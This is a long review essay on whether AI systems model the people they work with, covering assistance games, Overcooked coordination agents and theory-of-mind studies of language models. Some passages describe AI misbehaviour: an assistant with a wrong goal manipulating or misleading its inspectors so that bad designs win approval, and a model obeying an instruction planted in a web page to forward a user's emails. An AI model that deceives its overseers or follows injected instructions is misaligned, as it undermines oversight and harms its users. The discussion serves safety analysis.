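Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than when they built alone. The comparison with the assistant trained by imitation is less fair than it looks, because that assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions with a human helper. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method companies commonly use to train chat assistants, because it doesn't fit this game easily.

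Participants were especially impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would break the rest. But the assistant may not have recognised a message. The person may have broken the blocks simply because they were in the wrong place, and the assistant could treat that as evidence about the plan. Researchers could test this by comparing how the assistant responds when a person breaks a block in front of it, as a signal, and when she breaks one while she thinks it is busy elsewhere.

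Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive the user, because the reward depends on the user's real goal and not on her approval. In Minecraft, the researchers could calculate this reward because they had the plan of every house, but nobody has such a plan of what a real user wants. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing many task descriptions, then having one model play a user with one of those tasks and another judge whether the assistant completed it. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear, but what it learned to pursue would depend on how well the written tasks and the judge reflected what people care about.

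### The case for leaving people out

A machine that plays assistance games well has to learn a lot about people. Kumar and Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that this can be dangerous, and that researchers should put more effort into advanced AI that does not model humans. They list cooperative inverse reinforcement learning among the approaches that usually have such models built in.

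Their main worry is that an assistant could use the same knowledge to manipulate people, as the paperclip maximiser would. If a fault in design or training gave a helpful assistant the wrong goal, the assistant would already know enough about people to mislead those checking it.

Kumar and Garrabrant illustrate the problem with an AI that designs a city's transport system. People inspect its designs before anything is built. Suppose half of the designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the approved designs are good (0.45 / 0.50). If the AI has learned what inspectors like to see, inspectors might approve 80% of its bad designs, and only 53% of the approved designs would be good (0.45 / 0.85). Approval is therefore weaker evidence that a design is good when the AI can predict how inspectors will react.

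The argument leaves open whether an AI that knows little about passengers would produce fewer good designs to begin with. If only 10% of its designs were good, and inspectors were as accurate as before, half of the approved designs would be bad (0.09 / 0.18), which would roughly cancel the benefit of its ignorance.

Bugs are another reason for caution, because a bug that reverses an AI's goal is likely to matter less if the goal was to solve puzzles than if it was to give people what they want. Kumar and Garrabrant add that if an AI cared about human values, somebody could try to control it by threatening what people value, and that a very detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

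Avoiding these dangers mainly makes communication harder. A machine with no model of people couldn't learn anything from a cook who waits, or from the word a speaker didn't use. Somebody would have to tell it exactly what counts as success. If a planner asked for the shortest average journey time, it might close every station in the poorer suburbs, unable to predict that she would object. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that explicit instructions usually leave out things people care about, and that it is hard to see how a machine could turn a vague request into a correct specification without modelling humans.

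They are in effect proposing to build something like the machine that premise 3 describes, because they think it would be safer. People couldn't bargain with it, but they could still use it for well-defined work, and they could stop it by means that, like the log across the road, don't rely on its understanding them. Kumar and Garrabrant point to existing research on safely interrupting machines, confining them and limiting their side effects.

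How much a machine needs to know about people depends largely on its job. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins needs to know almost nothing about people, so it makes sense to keep human models out of it where possible. That approach is little help with a program that sells insurance, which needs to know a great deal about them. Kumar and Garrabrant also concede that tasks contain information about the people who set them. A transport system, for example, is for human passengers, and even a puzzle can reveal something about its designer.

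Supervision makes it even harder to keep a machine ignorant of people. Supervisors may want to check its reasoning as well as its answers, because bad reasoning can produce good answers for a while. But each time they approve or correct its reasoning, they give it evidence about how they judge. Keeping it ignorant of people would mean giving up much of this supervision, and with it a chance to notice that the machine was pursuing the wrong goal.

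## Cooking-game agents: when training produces a model of the partner

In an assistance game, designers build in a reason to learn about people. Researchers have used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* to study agents that have no such built-in reason and earn reward only for getting the work done. Many of these agents have trained only with copies of themselves, so they are closer than any other real system to the machine in premises 2 and 3.

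### The game and the first results

Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. They have to put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and take it to a serving area. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it, for instance by picking up an onion. The cooks cannot speak, and they share the score, so they have no conflict of interest.

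In self-play, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. This method had produced very strong programs for competitive games such as Go and StarCraft, but Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that it would do worse at cooperation. In a competitive game, an agent that picks a move worth 3 points against a perfect opponent earns more, perhaps 7, if the opponent makes a mistake. But in a cooperative game, the agent might pick a move that earns 8 points with a perfect partner and get only 1 because the partner makes a mistake.

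Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing together in five kitchens and divided the games for each kitchen into two sets. They trained one network to imitate the people in the first set and another to imitate those in the second. They then trained a new agent with the first imitator as its partner and tested the agent with the second imitator in place of a human.

The self-play agents did very well with their copies and much worse with the human stand-in. They struggled even to match an agent that only imitated people. Training three agents with one another, to give each some variety of partners, didn't solve the problem. The agent that had practised with an imitator clearly did better than both, though not as well as one that had practised with the stand-in.

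Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with an imitator scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulations, perhaps because real people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. The researchers had excluded 41 games from this analysis, many because the participants seemed to be testing the AI by getting in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over ordinary self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

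In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually expected everyone to go round in one direction for a given part of the job. When a person came the other way, the two kept colliding until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents used only the top one, and would stand waiting for the person to serve soup from it while the person was filling the other.

The successful agent had less of a model of its human partner than one might expect. During training, it treated the imitator's moves as part of how the kitchen behaved, much as AIXI treats people as part of its environment. It had learned how to act around people in general, but its network had no memory, so it couldn't discover during a game that a particular partner was slow or always used the bottom pot.

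A separate experiment gave agents an explicit model of their partner. One planning program calculated the best plan for both cooks, took the first step, and recalculated after seeing what its partner did. It did well with a copy of itself and badly with the human stand-in, largely because it planned for a partner who moved far more efficiently than people do. A planner that had an exact copy of the stand-in's decision rule did much better. But when the planner used the other imitator as its model, it often got stuck in a loop and scored little or nothing. Neither the planner nor the stand-in made random choices, so nothing broke the loop. The experiment covered only two kitchens, but it shows that a slightly wrong model can be worse than none if the agent relies on it completely.

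### Unfamiliar situations or unfamiliar partners?

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. The imitators behaved more erratically than a self-play agent, so practising with them may have helped just by exposing the agent to more situations. The researchers thought this unlikely, but suggested that self-play might work better if a single agent had to learn many kitchens.

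Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, showed how easily the two explanations can be confused. In their "button game", Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. Each button has its own pair of bulbs, and lights the odd-numbered one for one animal and the even-numbered one for the other. Bob sees which bulb is lit and has to guess the animal. He can always get it right by checking whether the bulb's number is odd or even, whichever button Alice pressed. But a Bob who trained with an Alice who always pressed the same button has never seen the other bulbs, and he fails with a new Alice. A Bob who trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random succeeds with every Alice, without knowing anything about any particular partner.

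Gessler and colleagues then trained ten agents separately for each of the five *Overcooked* kitchens and paired them with one another. They repeated the experiment, but this time they occasionally let the agents play together during training, saved some of the situations that arose, and used these as starting points for further self-play. The agents still trained only with themselves, but they had to continue from situations that an unfamiliar partner might create.

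| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with itself | With another agent | More varied starts: with itself | With another agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the last three kitchens, agents scored a total of 283 points less with strangers. The more varied starts reduced this loss to 123 points, so unfamiliar situations explain a little over half of it. Gessler and colleagues describe the gap as nearly closed, which is true of Forced Coordination but not of Coordination Ring. Agents there still scored 71 points less with strangers, although their scores with strangers more than doubled and no pairing failed completely.

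The strangers in this experiment were other programs trained in the same way, but people create different situations. These agents had no trouble in Cramped Room, yet Gessler and colleagues found that the agents released by Carroll and colleagues could fail there if a human left plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion. Even agents trained with a model that imitated humans failed this way.

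Gessler and colleagues therefore designed new kitchens in which the agents need to exchange information. There are several recipes, and in some kitchens only one cook can see which soup to make. The cooks can lose points for making the wrong soup. The table gives results for the simpler version of each kitchen.

| How one cook can tell the other the recipe | Ordinary self-play: with itself | With another agent | More varied starts: with itself | With another agent |
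|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pay to press a button that displays it | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |
| Invent a signal and see whether the delivery was right | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |
| Put the right ingredients in the pot | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |

Agents that trained with copies of themselves had learned private codes, such as leaving an ingredient on the middle counter. Strangers didn't know these codes, and some agents kept delivering the wrong soup when paired with them. Practice in more varied situations hardly helped with invented signals. It helped much more in the last kitchen, probably because putting the right ingredients in the pot is already part of making the soup, so it means much the same whoever does it. The benefit was small, though, in a larger version of that kitchen.

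Experience with many situations can therefore make up for much of what an agent doesn't know about its partner, as long as both cooks can see everything that matters. But an agent can't learn from that experience what a stranger's private signal means.

### Practice in many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, carried out the test that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. They wrote a program that could generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens and trained an agent in them entirely by self-play, without a human, an imitation of one, or any other partner.

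The researchers first tried the idea in a simpler game, where two agents on opposite sides of a grid each have to reach a different green square. If the squares never move, a pair can learn that red always goes up and blue always goes down, but two agents from different pairs may both go up and head for the same square. When the squares and starting positions changed from game to game, agents learned to avoid this. Paired with strangers on a layout they had never seen, they scored 0.931, compared with 0.955 for a player that responded perfectly to its partner. A fixed habit is of little use when the squares keep moving, so the agents probably had to learn to respond to the current layout and to where the other agent was heading.

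In *Overcooked*, 80 people played with the agents in the two hardest of the original kitchens, 40 in each. The agent trained in many kitchens had not trained in either of these, while its main competitors had trained in the kitchen where they played. It still scored more with people than ordinary self-play agents did, and significantly more than an agent trained with a varied population of partners. People also rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating, and it collided with them less than any other agent did.

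This result counts against the view that an agent has to model people to cooperate with them. But the best score went to E3T, a method that adds randomness to the training partner's moves and uses a separate network to predict the partner's next move. It is hard to say how much that network contributed, since E3T had also trained in the test kitchen. In 100 new kitchens, E3T scored zero. The agent trained with a population did no better there, so training with many partners is not enough if the agent has trained in only one kitchen.

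High ratings for adaptability don't show whether an agent keeps track of its partner either. A cook that always steps aside when somebody approaches will seem considerate to everyone, though it treats them all the same. Jha and colleagues suggest that their agent had learned a general norm of this kind, and that stepping aside may have lowered its score.

An explicit model of the partner can still give an advantage in a familiar kitchen. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, grouped their training partners by playing style and trained a specialist agent for each group. During a game, other networks inferred the new partner's immediate intentions, such as fetching an onion or delivering a dish, and chose the specialist for the group the partner most resembled. This method did at least as well as a single all-round agent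 in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the room. The partners were all artificial, and the researchers supplied the list of intentions, so the experiment shows that such a model can be useful but not that an agent would develop one by itself.

### Partners worth keeping track of

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent would form a model of its partner if nobody built one in. They used a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers from each time step to the next as a general memory. No part of the network was reserved for information about other agents, and its training never rewarded it for predicting them. It was rewarded only for delivering soup, apart from some early bonuses for useful steps in cooking.

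The agent's partners differed in how quickly they could do two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup. For example, a partner with a delay of 1 for the first job and 9 for the second was fast with onions and very slow with dishes. The agent couldn't see these delays, but it had an extra action that assigned its partner a job, and the partner always obeyed. To use this action well, the agent had to find out what each partner was good at.

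Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with three others:

| Agent | Memory | Varied partners | Could assign the partner's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Without memory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Single partner | Yes | No | Yes |
| Without influence | Yes | Yes | No |

Across five small kitchens, the full version delivered more soup than either the agent without memory or the agent trained with a single partner. It was also better at giving each partner the job that partner did faster.

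To find out what the agents remembered, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers trained separately from the agent to predict the partner's speed from the numbers in the agent's memory. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than chance. Their accuracy rose as the agent gained experience of its partner, and it rose most for the full version. It was much lower for the agent that couldn't assign jobs, even though that agent had met the same range of partners and had seen each of them do both jobs.

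A calculation with invented numbers shows why influence might matter so much. Suppose half of all partners are good with ingredients and half are good at serving. A team delivers 10 soups if the partner has the right job and 4 if not. An agent that gives every partner the same job averages 7. If it first tries each partner at both jobs, which loses 1 soup, and then assigns the right one, it delivers 9. Remembering how the partner did therefore adds 2 soups. It adds nothing if all partners are alike, since the agent can learn the right job once, or if the agent has no choice to make that depends on the partner.

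The motive can also disappear if the agent becomes too capable. Suppose it can do most of the work itself, so that the team delivers 10 soups when the partner has the right job and 9 when it has the wrong one. Ignoring the partner's abilities now gives an average of 9.5, while testing them still leaves only 9. Similarly, when Mon-Williams and colleagues made their agent faster, it settled on a way of playing that didn't depend on its partner. They had to slow it down to make learning about its partner useful, but if they slowed it too much, it failed to learn the game properly. A machine much faster than the people around it might also have little reason to learn how they differ, at least for work it can do alone.

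### What the probes and the new partners show

A probe shows that a network contains some information, but not whether the network uses it. For example, the agent trained with a single partner had never had a reason to tell partners apart, yet probes could read different partners' speeds from its memory more accurately than from the memory of the agent without influence. A slow partner leaves onions lying around and pots half full for longer, and a memory of recent events can contain traces of this whether or not the agent uses them.

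The agent without influence is also an imperfect comparison because it could not see its partner at the second job until the halfway point, while an agent that assigns jobs can see its partner at either job at any time. Some of the difference between their memories may therefore come from what they could observe rather than what was useful to remember.

The agent's choices are better evidence that it used the information. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game with one that had the opposite strengths, without telling the agent or resetting its memory. Soup production fell, then recovered as the agent moved the new partner to the other job. The agent had trained with occasional replacements like this, but it couldn't know whether or when one would happen, so it must have reacted to how the work was going. An even stronger test would be to change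 only the numbers in its memory that represent speed and see whether it assigned a different job.

Mon-Williams and colleagues say that their agents could also handle partners they had never met. Many of the test partners were new, but they differed only modestly from those in training. Training delays came from the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 9} and test delays from {0, 2, 3, 8, 10}, so 2 and 3 appear in both. Of the 25 possible pairs of test delays, 4 could already have occurred in training, 12 combine a familiar delay with a new one, and 9 have new delays for both jobs. They count 24 test partners as new, but the listed delays allow at most 21. The new delays are also close to the old ones: 8 lies between 7 and 9, while 0 and 10 are each one step outside the training range.

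The partners also did their jobs in the same way, because they all ran the same two networks and differed only in how often they could act. An unfamiliar partner that was fast but took unusual routes would have been a harder test. The probes' test was even easier, because the researchers trained them on 16 games with each partner and tested them on 4 more games with the same partners. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a probe could detect a new partner's speed.

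In a final experiment, the agents could sense only their own position, the direction they were facing and what they were holding. They never saw their partner, whose skill at preparing onions ranged from perfect competence to completely random movements. With six new partners in each kitchen, the agent with memory and varied training delivered an average of 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for an agent that had trained with one partner and 1.08 for one without memory.

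Mon-Williams and colleagues describe this as partner modelling in blind agents. The scores show that memory and varied partners helped a great deal, but soup counts alone can't show what the agent remembered. It may have kept an estimate of its partner's competence, or it may have learned a simpler rule, such as fetching onions itself if the pot wasn't full by a certain time. The partner had only one job here, so the agent could adapt only by changing its own work. This suggests that an agent can have a motive to model its partner without controlling it, as long as the agent's own best choice depends on who the partner is.

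### An agent that learns how skilled people are

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined varied partners with varied kitchens. The researchers first trained several agents by self-play in many kitchens, as Jha and colleagues had done, and saved each one at early, middle and late stages of training. This gave them partners with different habits and skill levels. They then trained a new agent to cook with all of these partners in many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the kitchen after each of its own moves. That state depends on what both cooks do, so the agent had to anticipate its partner to predict it well.

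A simple foraging game showed why training in varied environments may not be enough. The game had two goals, and two agents earned reward only when both stood on the same one. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions did well with new positions, but their scores fell with a new partner. When both the partner and the positions were new, they earned about half as much as the agent that had also trained with varied partners. In a game like this, one pair might learn to always go to the upper goal, and another to always go to the left one. These habits work wherever the goals are, so varying the positions doesn't discourage them. Mismatched habits mattered less in Jha and colleagues' game with two green squares, because the agents only had to keep out of each other's way.

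In *Overcooked*, 73 people each played one game with each of six types of agent, in one of the two kitchens that Jha and colleagues had used. Zhang and colleagues' agent had the highest average score in both kitchens, significantly ahead of the other five, which included Jha and colleagues' agent and three that had trained with varied partners in the same kitchen where they played. People also found the new agent more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test E3T, which had scored highest with people in the earlier study, so it is unclear which of the two agents would do better.

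The agent that had to predict the next state cooperated clearly better with strangers than an otherwise identical agent that didn't. Its success probably didn't come from an unusually varied set of partners. On the researchers' measure of how differently partners behaved in the same situation, its partners scored 0.299, while the other populations they examined scored 0.309 to 0.429.

The agent's internal states contained information about its partner's skill. A simple classifier could use them to tell whether an artificial partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The same method failed when Zhang and colleagues applied it to an agent that had trained only with itself, as premise 3 would lead one to expect of a machine whose only partners are copies. That agent could cook with strangers, but there was no sign that it distinguished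 between skilled and unskilled partners.

When Zhang and colleagues applied the classifier to games with people, the people it placed in the "late" group reported the most experience with *Overcooked*. The relationship was loose, and self-reported experience is an imperfect measure of skill. The agent could also predict people's movements better than chance, and more accurately when the person was playing well. Good players may simply be easier to predict, because there are fewer good moves than bad ones.

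Zhang and colleagues went beyond a probe and compared what the agent did in identical situations with different partners. In one situation, the agent was holding an onion, the nearest pot contained one onion, and a pot further up contained two. With a skilled partner, the agent usually put its onion in the nearest pot, presumably because the partner would soon bring another. With an unskilled partner, it was more likely to go to the upper pot, where its onion would complete a soup. The kitchen looked the same in both cases, so only the agent's memory of earlier events could explain the difference. Partner skill affected the agent's choices in this way in all five original kitchens.

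This is good evidence that the agent used what it had learned about its partner. It is weaker evidence about whether such a model would arise without help, because the prediction task directly trained the agent to anticipate its partner. The model also seems fairly crude. Zhang and colleagues report that it captures a partner's general skill level but not the details of what a particular partner intends.

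Together with the results of Mon-Williams and colleagues, these experiments support a limited version of premise 3. Agents that practise only with copies of themselves have little reason to learn how partners differ, and may not do so. Practising with a few programs of varying ability is enough to teach them, if they earn more by treating those programs differently. The agents had no evolutionary history of social life, and some had no component designed for understanding others. A machine that works with many people will usually face partners who differ far more than these did, though it may need further training to benefit. The agents' networks didn't change during a game, so they could adapt to a new partner only as far as their training had prepared them.

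### A slow partner and a partner with something to say

An agent can track a partner's speed without modeling the partner as a mind. It could use the same kind of memory to learn that one pot cooks in 20 steps and another in 40, and so to use the faster pot first. The partners in Mon-Williams and colleagues' study were much like pots in this respect. They did whatever job the agent assigned, at a fixed rate, and never tried to tell it anything.

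This is still an individual representation in a weak sense, because it stands for the particular partner in the current game. But premise 4 concerns a sender who means something. Knowing a partner's speed doesn't meet even Richard Moore's less demanding standard, because that knowledge doesn't help the agent notice that its partner is addressing it.

The kitchens with hidden recipes come closer, and so does a small guessing game by Ni and colleagues. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of the letters A to D. Bob can guess the number or decline to guess. A correct guess earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Bob then learns the true number. Each pair that trains together invents its own code.

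If Bob keeps using his old code with a new Alice, he will interpret one letter in four correctly on average and lose about 8 points over the game. If he instead assumes only that she always uses the same letter for the same number, he can decline to guess when he first sees a letter, remember what it turned out to mean, and work out the fourth letter by elimination. He would then earn about 13 points out of 16. To do this, he needs a record of this particular Alice's code, kept separate from everyone else's.

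Bob has good reason to learn this, since his partners vary and his score depends on understanding them. Yet Ni and colleagues found that a single Bob had more trouble adapting as he was trained with more Alices, and tended towards one fixed way of playing. A method that inferred which known Alice a new one most resembled, then used the Bob suited to that known Alice, did better. So ordinary training won't necessarily teach an agent a skill, even when the skill would raise its score. Learning a partner's code within a few rounds may be much harder for such a network than learning whether a partner is slow.

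Bob might have earned his 13 points while treating Alice as an instrument. He could learn the scale of an unlabelled thermometer in the same way, by comparing its readings with the temperatures he later discovered. But an instrument doesn't change its scale to suit the person reading it, and Alice might. If she can see Bob's guesses and notices that he keeps taking B to mean 3, she might start using B for 3 to help him. If Bob sees her only as a source of letters, he will conclude that the code has become unreliable and may stop guessing. If he realises that she wants him to get the number right, he can work out why she changed and keep his own interpretation, so that they don't both switch at once.

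## Language models: what learning from human text supplies

In the guessing game with letters, Bob has to learn a new code for every Alice. A language model starts with a code that people already share, because it learns from text they wrote for one another. It is first trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), but what comes next often depends on what the writer knows and wants, which varies from person to person.

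### Why a text predictor would track beliefs

Suppose a story begins like this. Priya leaves her passport in the desk and goes out. Her brother borrows it and puts it in his suitcase. An hour later Priya comes home to pack, and she goes to get her passport from the...

The next word is probably "desk", although the passport is in the suitcase. If the story had added that her brother rang to tell her, the next word would probably be "suitcase". The passport is in the same place in both versions, so a predictor that tracks only the passport's location will get one of the two words wrong.

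Training penalises a model by log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. This comparison of three predictors uses invented numbers and assumes that Priya doesn't know about the move in nine out of ten stories like this.

| What the predictor does | Probabilities it gives | Average penalty |
|---|---|---:|
| Follows the passport | 0.9 to where the passport is | 3.00 bits |
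| Assumes people look where they left things | 0.9 to "desk", 0.1 to "suitcase" | 0.47 bits |
| Tracks what Priya has found out | 0.99 to where she thinks it is | 0.01 bits |

Tracking beliefs gives the lowest penalty, so training favours it. But the simple rule in the second row achieves about 85% of the improvement without representing Priya's beliefs. A model might learn the rule early and take much longer to learn to track beliefs.

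Words like this are also a small part of any text, which may help explain why models need so much of it. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Large Language Models* that models need several orders of magnitude more language than children do to start passing theory-of-mind tests. They suggest that fiction is a large part of what models learn from. Little Red Riding Hood, for example, doesn't know that the wolf has eaten her grandmother and taken her place in bed, and the story makes little sense to a reader who misses this.

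So human text supplies much of the material that premise 3 says a machine would lack. A language model can learn from the results of people's social lives without having a social life of its own. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, ask whether a machine can have the benefits of theory of mind without the pressures behind it in humans, such as the need for trust and the risk of ostracism. Language models are a partial test of this, because they learn from text written by people who were under those pressures.

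A model trained only to predict text may not answer a question put to it. If someone types "Where is the nearest chemist?", it might continue with directions, or with "Where is the nearest bank?", as a phrasebook would. Companies therefore train the model further, typically on examples of requests with good replies and then by rewarding replies that people or automatic checks rate highly. The model earns more reward by responding to the request than by merely continuing the text.

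This training gives the model a habit of responding to messages, but the model rarely has to recognise one in the sense used in premise 4. The user's text arrives in a marked place, whereas the driver on the dark road had to realise that the waving was meant for him. Models are more prone to the opposite mistake. If a web page contains an instruction to forward somebody's emails to a stranger, a model reading the page for its user may obey, even though the user didn't ask it to.

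### Passing and failing false-belief tests

Stories like the one about Sally and Anne appear many times on the internet, so a model could pass the standard test from memory. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Michal Kosinski (2024) tried to rule this out by having a research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks. GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-old children do.

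Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave models and people a wider set of tests. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) reports that GPT-4 did better than people at understanding irony, hints and the Strange Stories, but not at recognising social blunders. Many of these tests came from earlier publications, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training.

Tomer Ullman (2023) had already shown how fragile such results could be. In one standard task, a woman finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn, and the model must say what she thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 correctly answered chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that she would believe it held popcorn. A simple rule would produce this kind of mistake, because most stories about mislabelled bags involve a false belief.

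GPT-3.5 is now very old, but van Duijn and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which models still sometimes reasoned as if a character who could see the truth had a false belief. Strachan and colleagues found that people also make mistakes on altered tasks, so one such mistake doesn't show that a model has no theory of mind.

A contribution by Nutchanon Yongsatianchot to *ToM4AI 2026* reports that GPT-5 was almost perfect on a false-belief test and showed no curse of knowledge. Human adults often show this bias, which pulls their estimates of what somebody else believes towards what they know themselves. Its absence suggests that GPT-5 doesn't rely on crude empathy, which would produce it.

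### Where a model keeps a character's beliefs

A model could answer a false-belief question correctly by following a rule or by keeping a record of what the character believes. To find out which, Zhu and colleagues, in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), gave false-belief stories to two small models and trained probes on their attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to later ones. They trained one set of probes to read out what was true in the story and another to read out what the main character believed.

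Many heads contained accurate information about the truth. Most contained no information about the character's belief that the probes could use, but some represented both the truth and the belief separately. The "self" in the paper's title is an all-knowing reader of the story, so this isn't evidence that the models represented themselves. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the researchers also pushed the models' internal activity in the directions the probes had found. This changed performance on theory-of-mind tasks, including some the probes had not been trained on, so the models were probably using this information. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that many heads in a model that processes video also represent a character's belief.

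Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, went further and worked out how a model finds the answer. Their stories all had the same form. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, for example, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes is in the cup. Llama-3-70B, the main model they studied, does this in five steps:

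1. It labels the characters, containers and drinks by their order in the story. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second container and coffee is the second drink.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and the cup next to the label "second drink".
3. When it reads the question, it copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the place where it is about to answer.
4. It looks back for a drink stored with those two labels, and retrieves "second drink".
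5. It uses that label to look back again, and retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues tested this by copying part of the model's internal activity from one story into another. In the second story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with another drink. The model should answer "tea". A model processes text in a series of layers, and they copied its activity at the position of the answer, one layer at a time.

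When they copied a layer after the 56th, the model reading the original story answered "tea", because the model had already retrieved the word by that point. When they copied a layer between the 34th and the 52nd, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This makes sense if those layers contain the label "first drink", since the first drink in the original story is beer. A simple association between Carla and coffee would not explain this answer.

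They also studied stories that say whether one character can see the other. When asked what Bob believes is in the cup, the model should answer "coffee" if he can see Carla and "unknown" if he can't. The researchers copied the model's activity from a story in which he could see her into one in which he couldn't. Copying it at the sentence about what Bob can see changed the answer to "coffee", but only between layers 10 and 23. Copying it at the question and answer worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, they had to copy both. Apparently the model uses information from the sentence about what Bob can see around those layers to determine whether Carla's actions should affect Bob's beliefs.

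These labels are simple individual representations, because the model keeps what Bob knows separate from what Carla knows. But Prakash and colleagues used 80 stories that the model already answered correctly, and they instructed it to say "unknown" when a character was unaware of something. No character in the basic stories has a false belief, because each container is filled only once and a character either knows what is in it or doesn't. The researchers report finding the same mechanism in a more varied set of stories and in two other models.

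### Answering a question about a mind and acting on the answer

Riemer and colleagues (2025) distinguish "literal" theory of mind, the ability to answer questions about what others think, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to act on that understanding. Someone who knows that Priya will look for her passport in the desk, for example, might still forget to tell her where it really is. The title of Riemer and colleagues' paper describes theory-of-mind benchmarks as "broken" for language models.

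Saad and colleagues tested whether models could act on unclear instructions. In one scenario, a simulated person walks across a grid, stops beside a red door and asks the assistant to get the red key. To reach the gem she seems to want, she must go through the red door and then a yellow one, so a good assistant brings both keys. Of the 20 instructions, 8 were clear, 6 left out something important and 6 were ambiguous.

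GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as 52 human participants when their prompt included seven worked examples of the reasoning. The participants had seen only two sample problems, so the comparison somewhat favours the models. Still, bringing the yellow key requires guessing what the speaker wants, which is most of what a listener must do in Moore's account of communication. The models didn't have to notice that the speaker was addressing them, because the prompt made this clear.

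*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test. Several agents share a simulated house, but each can enter only some of the rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages. One agent might know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another can reach it. The agents succeed if everything ends up in the right place. Afterwards, the researchers ask each agent what the others know, such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in. They included only tasks that agents could complete when they all had all the information, so failures should come mainly from poor communication.

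The table shows the average success rate on a single attempt. "Hard" tasks came from a generator given more examples of tasks that earlier models had failed.

| Model | Standard: completed task | Standard: answered correctly | Hard: completed task | Hard: answered correctly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
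| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often say what their partners know but can't reliably use that information. They emphasise that the models answered 45% of the questions correctly, while no model completed any hard task in all three attempts. This comparison overstates the gap, because the 45% is an average over single attempts, and the comparable figure for completing hard tasks is about 5%.

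This is still a large gap, but it doesn't appear in the standard tasks, where the models on average completed 19% and answered 19% correctly. Both Gemini models were better at acting than at answering. The researchers derived the hard tasks mostly from ones that earlier models had failed to complete, which partly explains the low completion rates. The percentages imply that each set contained only 40 tasks, although the paper says 150. For the last three models in the table, some attempts were missing and counted as failures.

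A gap can also arise simply because acting takes more steps. Suppose a task requires six separate judgements about what others know, and Gemini-Pro gets each one right 63.3% of the time. It would then get all six right in

0.633⁶ ≈ 6%

of attempts, close to the 6.7% it achieved. This is only an illustration, but it shows that a model could use everything it gets right about its partners and still fail most of the time.

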